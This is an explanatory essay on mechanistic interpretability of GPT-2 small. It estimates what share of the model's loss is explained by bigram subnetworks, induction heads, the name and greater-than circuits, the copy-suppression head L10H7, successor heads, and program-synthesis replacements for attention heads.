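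Bigrams could still account for a large share, depending on the baseline. The next table shows what different bigram losses would mean, using GPT-2 small's OpenWebText loss of 3.12 nats and an assumed loss of 7.5 nats for single-token frequencies:

| Bigram loss, for illustration (nats) | Recovered from uniform guessing | Recovered from single-token frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 76% | 57% |
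| 5.5 | 69% | 46% |
| 6.0 | 63% | 34% |

Single-token frequencies are the more informative baseline. An error of half a nat in the bigram loss changes the result by more than 10 percentage points, so a guess based on another dataset or tokeniser isn't accurate enough.

The measurement would be fairly easy to make. Chang and Bergen have released their subnetworks for GPT-2 and Pythia. Someone could build a smoothed bigram table from one part of OpenWebText and compute its loss on another part. Running GPT-2 small on the same held-out text, once intact and once with only the bigram subnetwork, would give the other two losses.

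The table's loss would show how much of GPT-2 small's performance bigrams could account for in principle, and the subnetwork's loss would show how much this set of weights achieves. If the subnetwork's loss were much higher, its probabilities would contain a systematic error that the correlation of 0.979 doesn't reveal. Running the random-layer control on the same text would also be useful, because if a mask over random layers achieved nearly the same loss, that would again suggest that most of the subnetwork's performance comes from the mask.

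## What induction heads account for in ordinary text

A table of corpus counts gives the surname "Dursley" the same low probability on every page of a Harry Potter book. GPT-2 small predicts it better because its induction heads detect repeats within the text. These heads matter a great deal on text made entirely of repeats, but removing the five clearest ones raises the loss on ordinary text by only about 0.09 nats.

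### The two steps in GPT-2 small

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found these five heads by running the model on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. In the copy, an induction head should attend to whatever came just after the current token the first time. The heads that did this most strongly were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. (L5H1 is head 1 in layer 5, counting both from zero.)

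The standard induction mechanism has two steps. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", head L4H11 first records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". An induction head such as L5H5 then uses this record to find "athan" and raise its logit.

Wang identified L4H11 from the weights alone, as the earlier head whose output directions in the residual stream best match those the five induction heads use to compute their keys.

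GPT-2 seems to have a second route, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* calls pointer arithmetic. At the second "N", an earlier head attends to the first "N" and copies its position, say position 1. The induction head shifts this forward by one and attends to position 2, where "athan" is. This route doesn't need a previous-token head.

That may be why L4H11 matters so little by itself. In Wang's test, GPT-2 small had a loss of 12.61 nats on the random tokens and 0.21 on their copy, a gain of 12.40 nats. Removing L4H11 reduced this gain by only 1.9 percent. Other previous-token heads could also have compensated for its removal.

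### Strict and fuzzy induction

Strict induction finds an earlier exact match of the current token and copies the token that followed that match. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

If the current token has occurred several times, a head can attend to all the tokens that followed it. Suppose "smiled" has followed "Mary" three times in a story and "left" has followed it once. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the four gives "smiled" three quarters of the weight. This is an in-context bigram prediction, calculated like a corpus bigram but with counts from the current text.

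When the same token has had different continuations earlier in the text, matching more than one token helps to select between them. After "Aunt Mary smiled. Cousin Mary left. Aunt Mary", a head that matches two tokens would predict "smiled". Redwood's scrubbing experiments also had to allow for matches longer than one token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) mentions such heads, called in-context n-gram heads, as a generalisation of induction heads.

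Other fuzzy forms match tokens that are similar but not identical. "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, so strict induction does not match them. Şahin and colleagues found that the two tokens' embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in a model with 1 billion parameters, where 1 means the same direction. A head that matches embeddings approximately could use what followed one token to predict what follows the other. Sometimes the tokeniser also splits a word in one place and leaves it whole in another, so there may be no single token to match.

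*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes much looser matching in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head attended to the corresponding word in another language, and another recognised which of four templates a line followed. Both also attended to the right tokens in repeated random sequences. A single head can therefore do both strict induction and more abstract matching, but these examples are weak evidence about GPT-2 small, which is a hundred times smaller.

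### The in-context learning score

The usual measure of how much a model gains from context is the in-context learning score, the difference between its loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. (The original paper subtracts them the other way round, so its scores are negative.)

In Anthropic's models, the score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period early in training and then stayed there. It was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

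Induction heads formed during the same period. Standard one-layer models can't form them and never gained much from context. One-layer models did show the improvement when a change to their architecture let each key include information about the previous token, which makes induction possible in a single layer.

The most direct evidence came from removing heads after training. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the score. Ablation is a principled measure in these models because, with attention patterns held fixed, the heads' contributions nearly add up. The researchers explain that this is no longer true in models with MLPs. An MLP might rely on two heads but function reasonably well with either, so removing one head at a time would miss the contribution of both. For small models with MLPs, the researchers considered their ablations only suggestive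 evidence that induction heads produce most of the score.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its larger models. For those models, the case for induction heads rests on timing and on similarity to the small models. The main alternative explanation it considers is that larger models form other mechanisms at the same time, also built from heads in different layers, and that these together matter more than induction.

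Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later used ablations to compare induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, including GPT-2 small. Function-vector heads output a compact representation of a task, such as translating a word. They mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model completes a task correctly after seeing ten examples in its prompt.

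The score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. In the smallest models, including GPT-2 small, removing either type did not clearly change the score more than removing random heads did.

This is evidence, though not conclusive, against a large role for induction heads in GPT-2 small's score. Yin and Steinhardt left in place any induction head that was also among the top 2 percent of function-vector heads (about three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads). Backup heads may have compensated for the ones they removed. The score also doesn't change when damage raises the loss equally at both positions.

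Even if induction heads produced all of the 0.4 nats, they would explain only 9 percent of GPT-2 small's improvement over predicting from single-token frequencies. That improvement is about 4.4 nats, from an assumed loss of 7.5 nats to the model's 3.12 nats on OpenWebText. Most of it must come from grammar, common phrases and other things that already help by the 50th token. The 0.4 nats leave out any copying that helps before then, but there is less earlier text to copy from at that point.

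### How many tokens copying can predict

We can also estimate the share by counting the tokens that a copying rule could get right. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) splits this into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.2, the share of tokens that copying could predict.

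Both quantities rise with the length of the context. Passages of 1,024 tokens with no repeated pair are very rare, if they exist. Some of the repetition comes from the tokeniser, because splitting a word into pieces creates a pair that repeats whenever the word does.

Şahin and colleagues examined 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that 31.7 percent were copyable, meaning that they completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. Counting pairs of similar tokens as well raised the share to 52.5 percent, although the similarity threshold of 0.3 was loose. The contexts were twice as long as GPT-2 small's, so the share for GPT-2 small is probably somewhat lower.

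The 31.7 percent is an upper limit for strict copying, because any earlier match counts. If "the" has had forty different continuations in a text, the next token counts as copyable if it is any one of them, but the rule can predict only one.

Many copyable tokens are also easy to predict without copying. Let q be the probability that the rest of the model gives to the earlier continuation, and r the share of cases in which that continuation really comes next. If copying changes the probability from q to exactly r and scales all the other probabilities to fit, the average reduction in loss is:

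gain = r ln(r / q) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r) / (1 − q)]

With invented values of q and r:

| Current token | Earlier continuation | q | r | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | the | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| N | athan | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.91 |

Copying reduces the loss almost eighty times as much in the second case. It can also increase the loss. If an induction head raised the probability of "the" after "of" to 0.80, the average loss on the token after "of" would rise by 0.45 nats. Anthropic's researchers saw this kind of error in the opening of *Harry Potter*. After induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

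Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on artificial text, varying the number of repeats and their reliability. The results also suggest that reliability matters more. When 10 percent of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed only if reliability was above 0.2.

### Training without copyable tokens

Şahin and colleagues also trained a model whose loss excluded every copyable token. The model still received these tokens as input, but predicting them correctly did not lower its loss. For comparison, they trained a normal model and a third model whose loss excluded the same number of tokens at random. All three had 1 billion parameters.

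After 5,000 training steps, the normal model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 percent of the time, the random-omission model 93.5 percent and the model trained without copyable tokens 13.3 percent. Their losses on held-out text were 2.67, 2.70 and 3.76 nats.

The difference of 1.09 nats overstates how much induction reduces loss. The third model failed to learn copying, but it also had an incentive to avoid repeats, because its training loss counted only tokens that did not complete a repeated pair. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the right token in repeated sequences, six made that token less likely. Avoiding repeats would also affect predictions of common phrases such as "of the", which a model can predict without any induction head. If the whole increase fell on the 31.7 percent of tokens that could be copied, their loss would have risen by an average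 of 3.4 nats, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the right token by about 30.

The experiment is more informative about the in-context learning score. In the normal model, the score jumped early in training, as it had in Anthropic's models. The jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token was copyable. On those texts, the normal model's score did not differ significantly from that of the model trained without copyable tokens. So the jump seems to come mostly from copying, at least in a model of this size.

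The model trained without copyable tokens could still use context in other ways. On 34 tasks that required an answer based on examples, such as naming a country's capital, it was right 19.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for the normal model. We therefore shouldn't attribute everything a model learns from context to induction.

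### Removing the heads from GPT-2 small

Wang measured the contribution of induction heads in GPT-2 small directly, by replacing each head's output with its average. Wang then measured the gain from copying random tokens and the loss on 32 passages from the Pile, each 256 tokens long. Wang tested the five induction heads and also a group of 30 heads that contains them. An algorithm formed this group from the weights alone, by grouping heads that are well placed to pass information to each other.

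| Heads removed | Number | Copying gain destroyed | Rise in loss on the Pile (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

The five heads specialise in copying, since removing five random heads from the same layers typically destroyed only 0.5 percent of the gain. Other heads are also involved. Removing L4H11 and the other 24 heads separately does little damage, but removing them together does a great deal, which suggests that they back each other up.

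How much the five heads contribute on ordinary text depends on which other heads have been removed. Removing them from the intact model raises the loss by 0.09 nats, while removing them after the other 25 heads raises it by 0.20 nats, the difference between 0.31 and 0.51. If GPT-2 small's improvement over single-token frequencies on the Pile is also about 4.4 nats, these increases are 2 and 5 percent of it.

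The full group's 0.51 nats, or 12 percent, is probably too high an estimate for strict copying. The group includes two of the heads that complete sentences with names. Removing the 24 heads that have little effect on the copying gain still raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.21 nats, so they must be useful for other things. Collateral damage can make such estimates misleading. In another of Wang's experiments, deleting two carefully chosen directions from the residual stream destroyed 92.3 percent of the copying gain, slightly less than removing the 30 heads did, but raised the loss on the Pile by 1.6 nats.

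The short passages, by contrast, lower the estimate. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats between positions 50 and 500, in proportion to the logarithm of the position, it has fallen by only 0.28 nats at position 256. GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens, so its induction heads should reduce the loss more on full-length passages. Repeating the ablation at that length, and ablating random sets of heads on the same text for comparison, would give a better estimate.

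### Whether strict induction describes these heads

Removing a head measures the effect of everything it does, including anything other than induction. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues disagreed about this in their 2023 debate. The Redwood side claimed that no heads are "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". On one participant's preferred measure of how much of a head's activity an explanation captures, induction might be less than 1 percent of the explanation.

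Nanda thought 1 percent was far too low and proposed testing it by replacing the heads with code that does strict induction, then measuring how much of the loss from mean ablation the code recovers. The Redwood side agreed that the code would recover much more than 1 percent, perhaps 10 to 20 percent, and thought this was consistent with their causal scrubbing results. This was a rough estimate for language models in general, not a measurement of GPT-2 small.

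The original work found an induction term in the heads' weights but didn't show that the other terms were unimportant, and Nanda didn't claim that the heads do only induction. Nanda thought induction had many variants, including matching longer sequences, choosing between several earlier continuations and handling split words. But some heads look very much like induction heads while others look irrelevant to induction, and Nanda took this as evidence that models have a structure people can understand.

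The results from GPT-2 small partly support both positions. Wang's five heads differ sharply from random heads, as Nanda would expect. But the 60.8 percent was measured on repeated random tokens, which are ideal for strict induction, so it doesn't measure what the heads do on ordinary text.

Induction heads also seem to do more than copy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 small that adjust how confident its predictions are. Ablating induction heads greatly reduced the activity of most of these neurons. For one neuron in the last layer, ablating the top induction head lowered the average activation from about 9 to 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text lowered it only to about 8, even though an average contains no information about which token to copy. The researchers suggest that induction heads also send a general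 signal that a repeat is under way. Code that modeled these heads only by raising the copied token's logit would omit this signal.

If strict induction recovered 10 to 20 percent of the 0.09 nats, it would account for 0.01 to 0.02 nats of GPT-2 small's loss reduction on ordinary text. That is less than half a percent of the model's improvement over single-token frequencies. The fuzzy variants could raise the figure considerably, but researchers would have to specify each one precisely enough to run it in place of the heads.

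## What the named circuits and heads add on ordinary text

Induction can help wherever text repeats. Most other circuits researchers have traced in GPT-2 small apply to far fewer tokens, so even a circuit that does its task perfectly may barely change the average loss.

### From a task score to a share of loss

Converting a circuit's performance on its task into a share of the model's loss takes three steps:

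1. State the condition under which the circuit should matter, and count how often it arises in a random sample of web text.
2. Ablate the circuit at those positions and measure the average rise in loss.
3. Multiply the two numbers, then divide by the gap between the baseline's loss and the model's own.

share of the gap = (frequency of the condition × average rise in loss there) / (baseline loss − the model's own loss)

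Suppose a circuit lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000. It makes the right token about seven times as probable there, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.0002 nats, or about 0.01 percent of the 2.2-nat gap between GPT-2 small and the bigram baseline in the earlier worked example. It would take 11,000 such circuits, with no overlap between them, to close the gap. If the circuit gave the same 2-nat reduction on one token in 100, it would account for 0.9 percent of the gap.

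Rare conditions also take a lot of text to measure. A condition that arises once in 10,000 tokens gives only about 100 examples in a million tokens, and the rise in loss may vary widely between them.

The ablation in the second step should be limited to positions where the condition holds, because the same heads may do unrelated work elsewhere.

### Names and years

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their name circuit into seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, also find where "John" occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name from both groups to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers then raise the logit of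 "Mary". Negative name movers partly cancel this, and backup name movers take over if the main ones are missing.

On average, the full model gives "Mary" a logit 3.56 higher than "John". The circuit alone keeps 87 percent of this difference under mean ablation, though much less under causal scrubbing. A high percentage doesn't mean a circuit is complete. A smaller version without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's difference, or about 97 percent of it. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the model when they removed the same heads from both. But removing some sets of heads, found by search, left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart.

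A logit difference can also look much more impressive than the loss it saves. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of 35 to 1, and the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 49 percent, so "John" gets roughly 1.4 percent. If ablating the circuit made the two names equally likely without changing their combined probability, "Mary" would fall to about 25 percent. The loss would rise by only 0.67 nats, even though the whole logit difference had disappeared. (It would rise further if the ablation also made names in general less likely.)

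In real text, the token after "John gave a drink to" might be "the" or "a" instead of a name. If the circuit raises the probability of "Mary" from 25 to 49 percent and scales the other probabilities down proportionally, it lowers the loss by 0.67 nats when "Mary" comes next and raises it by 0.39 nats when anything else does. If "Mary" comes next half the time, the average reduction is 0.14 nats. Counting only the sentences that continue with "Mary" would more than double the estimated contribution, so the condition for counting a sentence should depend only on the text before the predicted token.

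*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces a second circuit, which handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should continue with a two-digit number above 32, and the last MLPs raise the probability of those numbers. The circuit is also active on some related tasks.

Scores for this circuit give credit for any valid year. For example, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a completion as correct if its two digits exceed those of the starting year. By that standard, "33" and "99" are equally good, but the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the year in the text.

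A simple calculation shows how much the comparison itself could save. Suppose that a model without the circuit spreads its probability evenly over all 100 possible endings, while a model with the circuit spreads it evenly over the valid ones:

| Starting year | Valid endings | Saving (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1702 | 97 | 0.03 |
| 1732 | 67 | 0.40 |
| 1790 | 9 | 2.41 |

The circuit would always pick a valid year in all three cases, but the reduction in loss differs by a factor of about 80. Its average contribution therefore depends on how often people write such sentences and which years they write about. The sentences that researchers generate for the task can't be used to estimate either one.

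### Copy suppression

Researchers have tested an explanation of one attention head, L10H7, directly on ordinary text, so the conversion doesn't require a separate count. L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, Callum McDougall and colleagues found that it mainly makes the model less confident about repeating words.

In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" after "and" because it has already occurred. The query of L10H7 at "and" reflects this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including "war". The same thing happens in a text about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. After "easy-to-guess", earlier layers predict another "Adobe", and L10H7 lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "passwords".

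The head's weights fit this account well. If the head attended to only one token, that token would be among the ten whose logits it lowered most for 84.7 percent of the vocabulary. Many of the exceptions are words like "of" and "the", whose earlier occurrence does little to predict whether they will come next. When given a query that represented a confident prediction of one token, the head attended more to that token than to any other in the vocabulary 95.7 percent of the time.

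The head's behaviour on real text is also consistent with copy suppression. On OpenWebText, the 5 percent of predictions where the head mattered most accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In a sample of these, 80 percent met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

### The 77 percent figure

The main test of the explanation removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. At each position, it ranks the earlier tokens by how strongly the model already predicts them as the next token. It estimates this with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into logits. It keeps what the head takes from the top 5 percent of these tokens and replaces the rest with averages. Of what the head takes from each top token, the test then keeps only the part that lowers that token's logit.

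The researchers compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's, using the KL divergence:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

The result was 76.9 percent of one head's direct effect on the output, in a model with 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

The explanation does slightly better on loss. It recovers 82 percent of the average loss that the head saves, but only 45 percent if the researchers add up the sizes of the changes on individual tokens and ignore their direction. An invented example with two tokens shows how the two figures can differ:

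| | First token | Second token | Net change | Total size of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head ablated | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| Only copy suppression left | +0.12 | −0.10 | +0.02 | 0.22 |
| Recovered | | | 80% | 56% |

This kind of cancellation is common for L10H7, which worsens the model's prediction almost as often as it improves it. Its average saving is the small difference between many larger gains and losses. The 82 percent figure is the relevant one for a share of the total loss, but the 45 percent figure indicates that the explanation misses much of what the head does on particular tokens.

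The test is also fairly lenient. L10H7 has the highest score, but the same restrictions recover more than half of the divergence for many other heads in the last three layers. One reason may be that the test keeps each head's real attention weights on the tokens it retains, so a high score doesn't require predicting those weights. The researchers say they can't predict exactly when or how much L10H7 will suppress a token.

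An early version of *Copy Suppression* describes a stricter test of this missing part. The test recalculated the attention to each earlier token using only how strongly the residual stream pointed towards predicting that token. Even with the head's output unrestricted, the explanation recovered just 25 percent of the divergence. It often missed cases in which the head suppressed names and related words. Adding related forms, such as plurals and capitalised versions, and fitting two numbers for each vocabulary token raised the score to 61 percent.

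That improvement makes the explanation much less simple. It adds two numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 100,500 in total, which is more than the 98,304 weights in the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The added numbers are easier to interpret than the weights, however.

Nanda, a co-author, gave a figure of 30 to 40 percent for a more specific explanation in the 2023 debate by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, presumably from another version of this test. Shlegeris replied that that figure did not amount to a complete explanation. Nanda countered that, as far as he knew, the researchers hadn't found any examples in which the head mattered for some other reason.

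The remaining errors provide some support for Nanda's view. After the adjustments, 57 of 6,000 predictions still differed from the model's by at least 0.1 nats. In 39 of them, L10H7 attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that it was often suppressing a name in a way the test missed. If so, the researchers have identified most of what the head does but only partly explained what triggers it.

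### The size of the effect in nats

Ablating L10H7's direct effect on the output raises GPT-2 small's loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102 nats, from about 3.03. Ablating its effect through later layers raises the loss by 0.0016 nats. Together, the two increases are about 0.3 percent of the model's assumed 4.4-nat improvement over single-token frequencies.

| Part of L10H7's effect | Loss saved (nats) | Share of 4.4 nats |
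|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.0102 | 0.23% |
| Explained by copy suppression (82%) | 0.0084 | 0.19% |
| Explained under the strictest test, if its 25% also held for loss | 0.0026 | 0.06% |

A footnote in *Copy Suppression* gives the head's direct effect as more than 0.05 nats, which is hard to reconcile with the measured 0.0102. Even the larger figure would be about 1 percent of the improvement.

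So one of the most thorough explanations of any component in GPT-2 small accounts for around a fifth of a percent of the model's performance. Most task circuits probably contribute far less. In the example at the start, a circuit that saved 2 nats on one token in 10,000 reduced the average loss by 0.0002 nats, about a fortieth as much.

### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that continue ordered sequences. After attending to "Monday", such a head makes "Tuesday" more likely, and it continues numbers, months and letters in the same way. The paper reports these heads in several model families, including GPT-2, but its detailed measurements are of a head in Pythia-1.4B, which has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

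They ran this model on 128 passages from the Pile, each 512 tokens long, and looked at every position where ablating the head's direct effect raised the loss. Continuing a sequence accounted for 38.2 percent of the head's reduction in loss at these positions. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copy earlier tokens, and predict larger numbers that weren't the next in sequence. Another 28.7 percent of the reduction fitted none of these categories. When they also included the head's influence on later layers, the share for sequences fell to 27 percent.

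The head is still very important for its main task. In all 64 numbered lists that the researchers collected, no other head had a larger direct effect on the logit of the correct next item. A test on lists alone would have made the head seem to have a single purpose.

Converting these percentages into a share of the model's loss would require the head's total effect in nats. The percentages also leave out the positions where the head makes predictions worse. If its harmful effects are as common as those of L10H7, its net contribution could be much smaller than the amount it reduces loss at the positions where it helps. Repeating the experiment on a successor head in GPT-2 small, with every position included, would give a figure to compare with the 0.0102 nats for L10H7.

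### Beyond the original templates

A circuit found with one kind of sentence may behave differently on others. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the name circuit on sentences that mention "Mary" more than once, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink.

The standard account of the circuit is that it rules out whichever name is repeated. This rule gives no answer when both names are repeated, and it should favour "John" when "Mary" occurs three times. The circuit chose "Mary" anyway, and by a wider margin than the full model did:

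| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The isolated circuit does better than the full model because the ablation removes confusing information. To isolate the circuit, researchers cut the connections outside it. The heads that detect repeated names can then pass on information only from the second "John", so the isolated circuit always steers away from "John". In the full model, the same heads also respond to the repeated "Mary", which makes the choice harder.

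Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on these sentences. The new circuits used all the same heads as the original circuit and shared 92 and 85 percent of their connections with it. This is good evidence that the heads have a role beyond the original template, although the list of connections was incomplete.

People in ordinary stories are usually mentioned many times, so sentences with several repeats may be more common than the original template. The rise in loss therefore has to be measured on the same natural sentences as the frequency. Multiplying the circuit's effect on the template by the frequency of all sentences in which someone gives something to someone would be a mistake.

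L10H7 also has a broader role than the name it was first given suggests. It seemed to be a negative name mover on sentences about Mary and John, and on repeated random tokens it looks like an "anti-induction" head, which makes the token that induction would predict less likely. *Copy Suppression* found that, across several families of models, heads that strongly do one of these things tend to do the other too. Adding separate contributions for the two tasks would count the same mechanism twice.

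### Whether a score picks the better circuit

A circuit can also score better than another on the usual measures but do worse on new sentences, which Geng and colleagues call misranking. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts on how closely their predicted probabilities matched the full model's, and on how often they gave the model's answer on new sentences (or a valid year, for the greater-than task).

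Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. Both comparisons used resampling, so the disagreement didn't come from a change in ablation type.

Misranking also occurred without any search. The researchers took the published circuits, swapped some of their connections for others, and compared the results:

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
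|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

With zero ablation, the score for the greater-than task was no better than chance. The circuits it incorrectly ranked higher gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the alternatives.

Part of the disagreement could come from the difference between the two measures. A circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall but still give a different top answer when two candidates are nearly tied. The ablations also contribute. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the signals that the isolated circuits would normally receive, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed.

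Neither measure is the next-token loss, so anyone choosing between circuits to explain a share of that loss should compare the circuits' losses directly, on text that wasn't used to find them and with more than one type of replacement. If the ranking depends on the replacement, the difference between the circuits may have little to do with how the intact model works.

### Different heads in retrained models

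A circuit in GPT-2 small may not exist in the same form in another model with the same architecture. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models that other researchers had trained on OpenWebText with different random seeds. To transfer an answer between sentences about names more than 90 percent of the time, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while exactly one pair of heads was enough in each of the other five models.

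GPT-2 small had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. The five retrained models provide a cleaner test because they share one training recipe. At a 95 percent threshold, some needed two heads and others three, although they were almost equally accurate.

These counts are sensitive to where researchers set the threshold. In one model, the smallest sufficient set grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training. A tiny change in the weights can raise a set's success rate from 94.9 to 95.1 percent, which is enough to pass the test and change the reported size of the circuit.

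Researchers can still measure how much a circuit contributes to GPT-2 small's loss, because that concerns one particular set of weights. But the answer may not hold for a retrained copy, even one with the same loss. This matters for pretraining compute recovered, which relies on a replica's training curve. The replica can show how loss falls during training, but not when the heads in the original learned their roles.

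## Replacing parts of the model with interpretable substitutes

Researchers have to find each circuit and head before they can add up their contributions. They can instead start from the whole model, replace some of its parts with interpretable substitutes, and measure the resulting loss directly in nats. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining performance comes from the substitutes and how much from the original parts that were not replaced.

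A substitute can be perfectly accurate but too long to be useful. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to rewrite a GPT-2-style transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, a small language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Under a simplifying assumption about normalisation, the program behaves exactly like the model. But the direct translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so for GPT-2 small's twelve layers it would be far too long to read. The researchers therefore prune whatever doesn't affect the output and replace the rest with familiar operations where they can. Other methods similarly accept some extra loss in return for a substitute that is shorter or easier to read.

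### Programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write a Python program for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Each program reads the text and outputs an attention pattern, the full table of a head's attention weights. They did the same for three other models, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

They first recorded each head's attention on TinyStories, the collection of simple children's stories that Nguyen also used. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a sample of the strongest weights, listed as pairs of tokens. For head L0H1, for example, "smile" attends to itself with a weight of 0.993 and "said" with a weight of 0.975. Claude had to use this list to write a function that would produce similar patterns for new sentences. The researchers ran the function, showed Claude where it had done best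 and worst, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. The 1,664 programs for the four models cost about $150 in total.

Some programs are very simple, such as one that attends mainly to the first token. Others use grammar. In *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, Hayes, Andreas and Li describe one from an earlier stage of the project. That program finds which words in a sentence depend on each other grammatically and divides each word's attention equally among the words linked to it.

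To compare a program with a head, the researchers measured how much their patterns overlap:

overlap = Σ min(head's weight, program's weight) / Σ max(head's weight, program's weight)

If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to one token and 0.3 to another, and the program gives all of its attention to the first, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54 percent. The best available programs for GPT-2 small's 144 heads have an average overlap of 69 percent according to the main text, but 61 percent according to an appendix. For 95.8 percent of the heads, the best program is one that Claude wrote for a different head, so the programs describe common patterns more than they explain individual heads.

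The researchers then replaced heads' attention weights in the running model with the programs' outputs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing 25 percent of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent, which is a loss increase of ln 1.16, or about 0.15 nats. The model then typically gives the right token about 14 percent less probability than before.

This is an overall result for several models. For GPT-2 small, the paper plots a curve but does not give its values. The curve rises steadily as programs replace more heads, but values read from the plot would be too imprecise for a calculation that depends on hundredths of a nat.

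Suppose the programs also raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.15 nats, and by the same amount on OpenWebText. That would be only 3 percent of the model's assumed 4.4-nat improvement over single-token frequencies. The programs couldn't be credited with the other 97 percent, because the other three quarters of the heads, all the MLPs and the embeddings are still in place and account for most of it. A fairer baseline is the loss after replacing the outputs of the same 36 heads with their averages. If that also raised the loss by about 0.15 nats, the programs would explain no more than the averages do.

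This is a realistic possibility because simple programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the value at the first position depends on the first token alone. A head that attends only to that position adds the same vector everywhere in the text, so a constant vector could probably replace it. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex. Some models answered questions slightly better with a few heads replaced, and they suggest this is because the replacement acted like pruning.

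They compared the programs with much worse patterns. Inserting a simple positional pattern into 5 percent of the heads of TinyLlama, one of the other models, raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent, or at least 2.4 nats. The programs do much better, but this is an easy test, because a wrong pattern can do more harm than no information at all, as Li and Janson's ablation results suggest.

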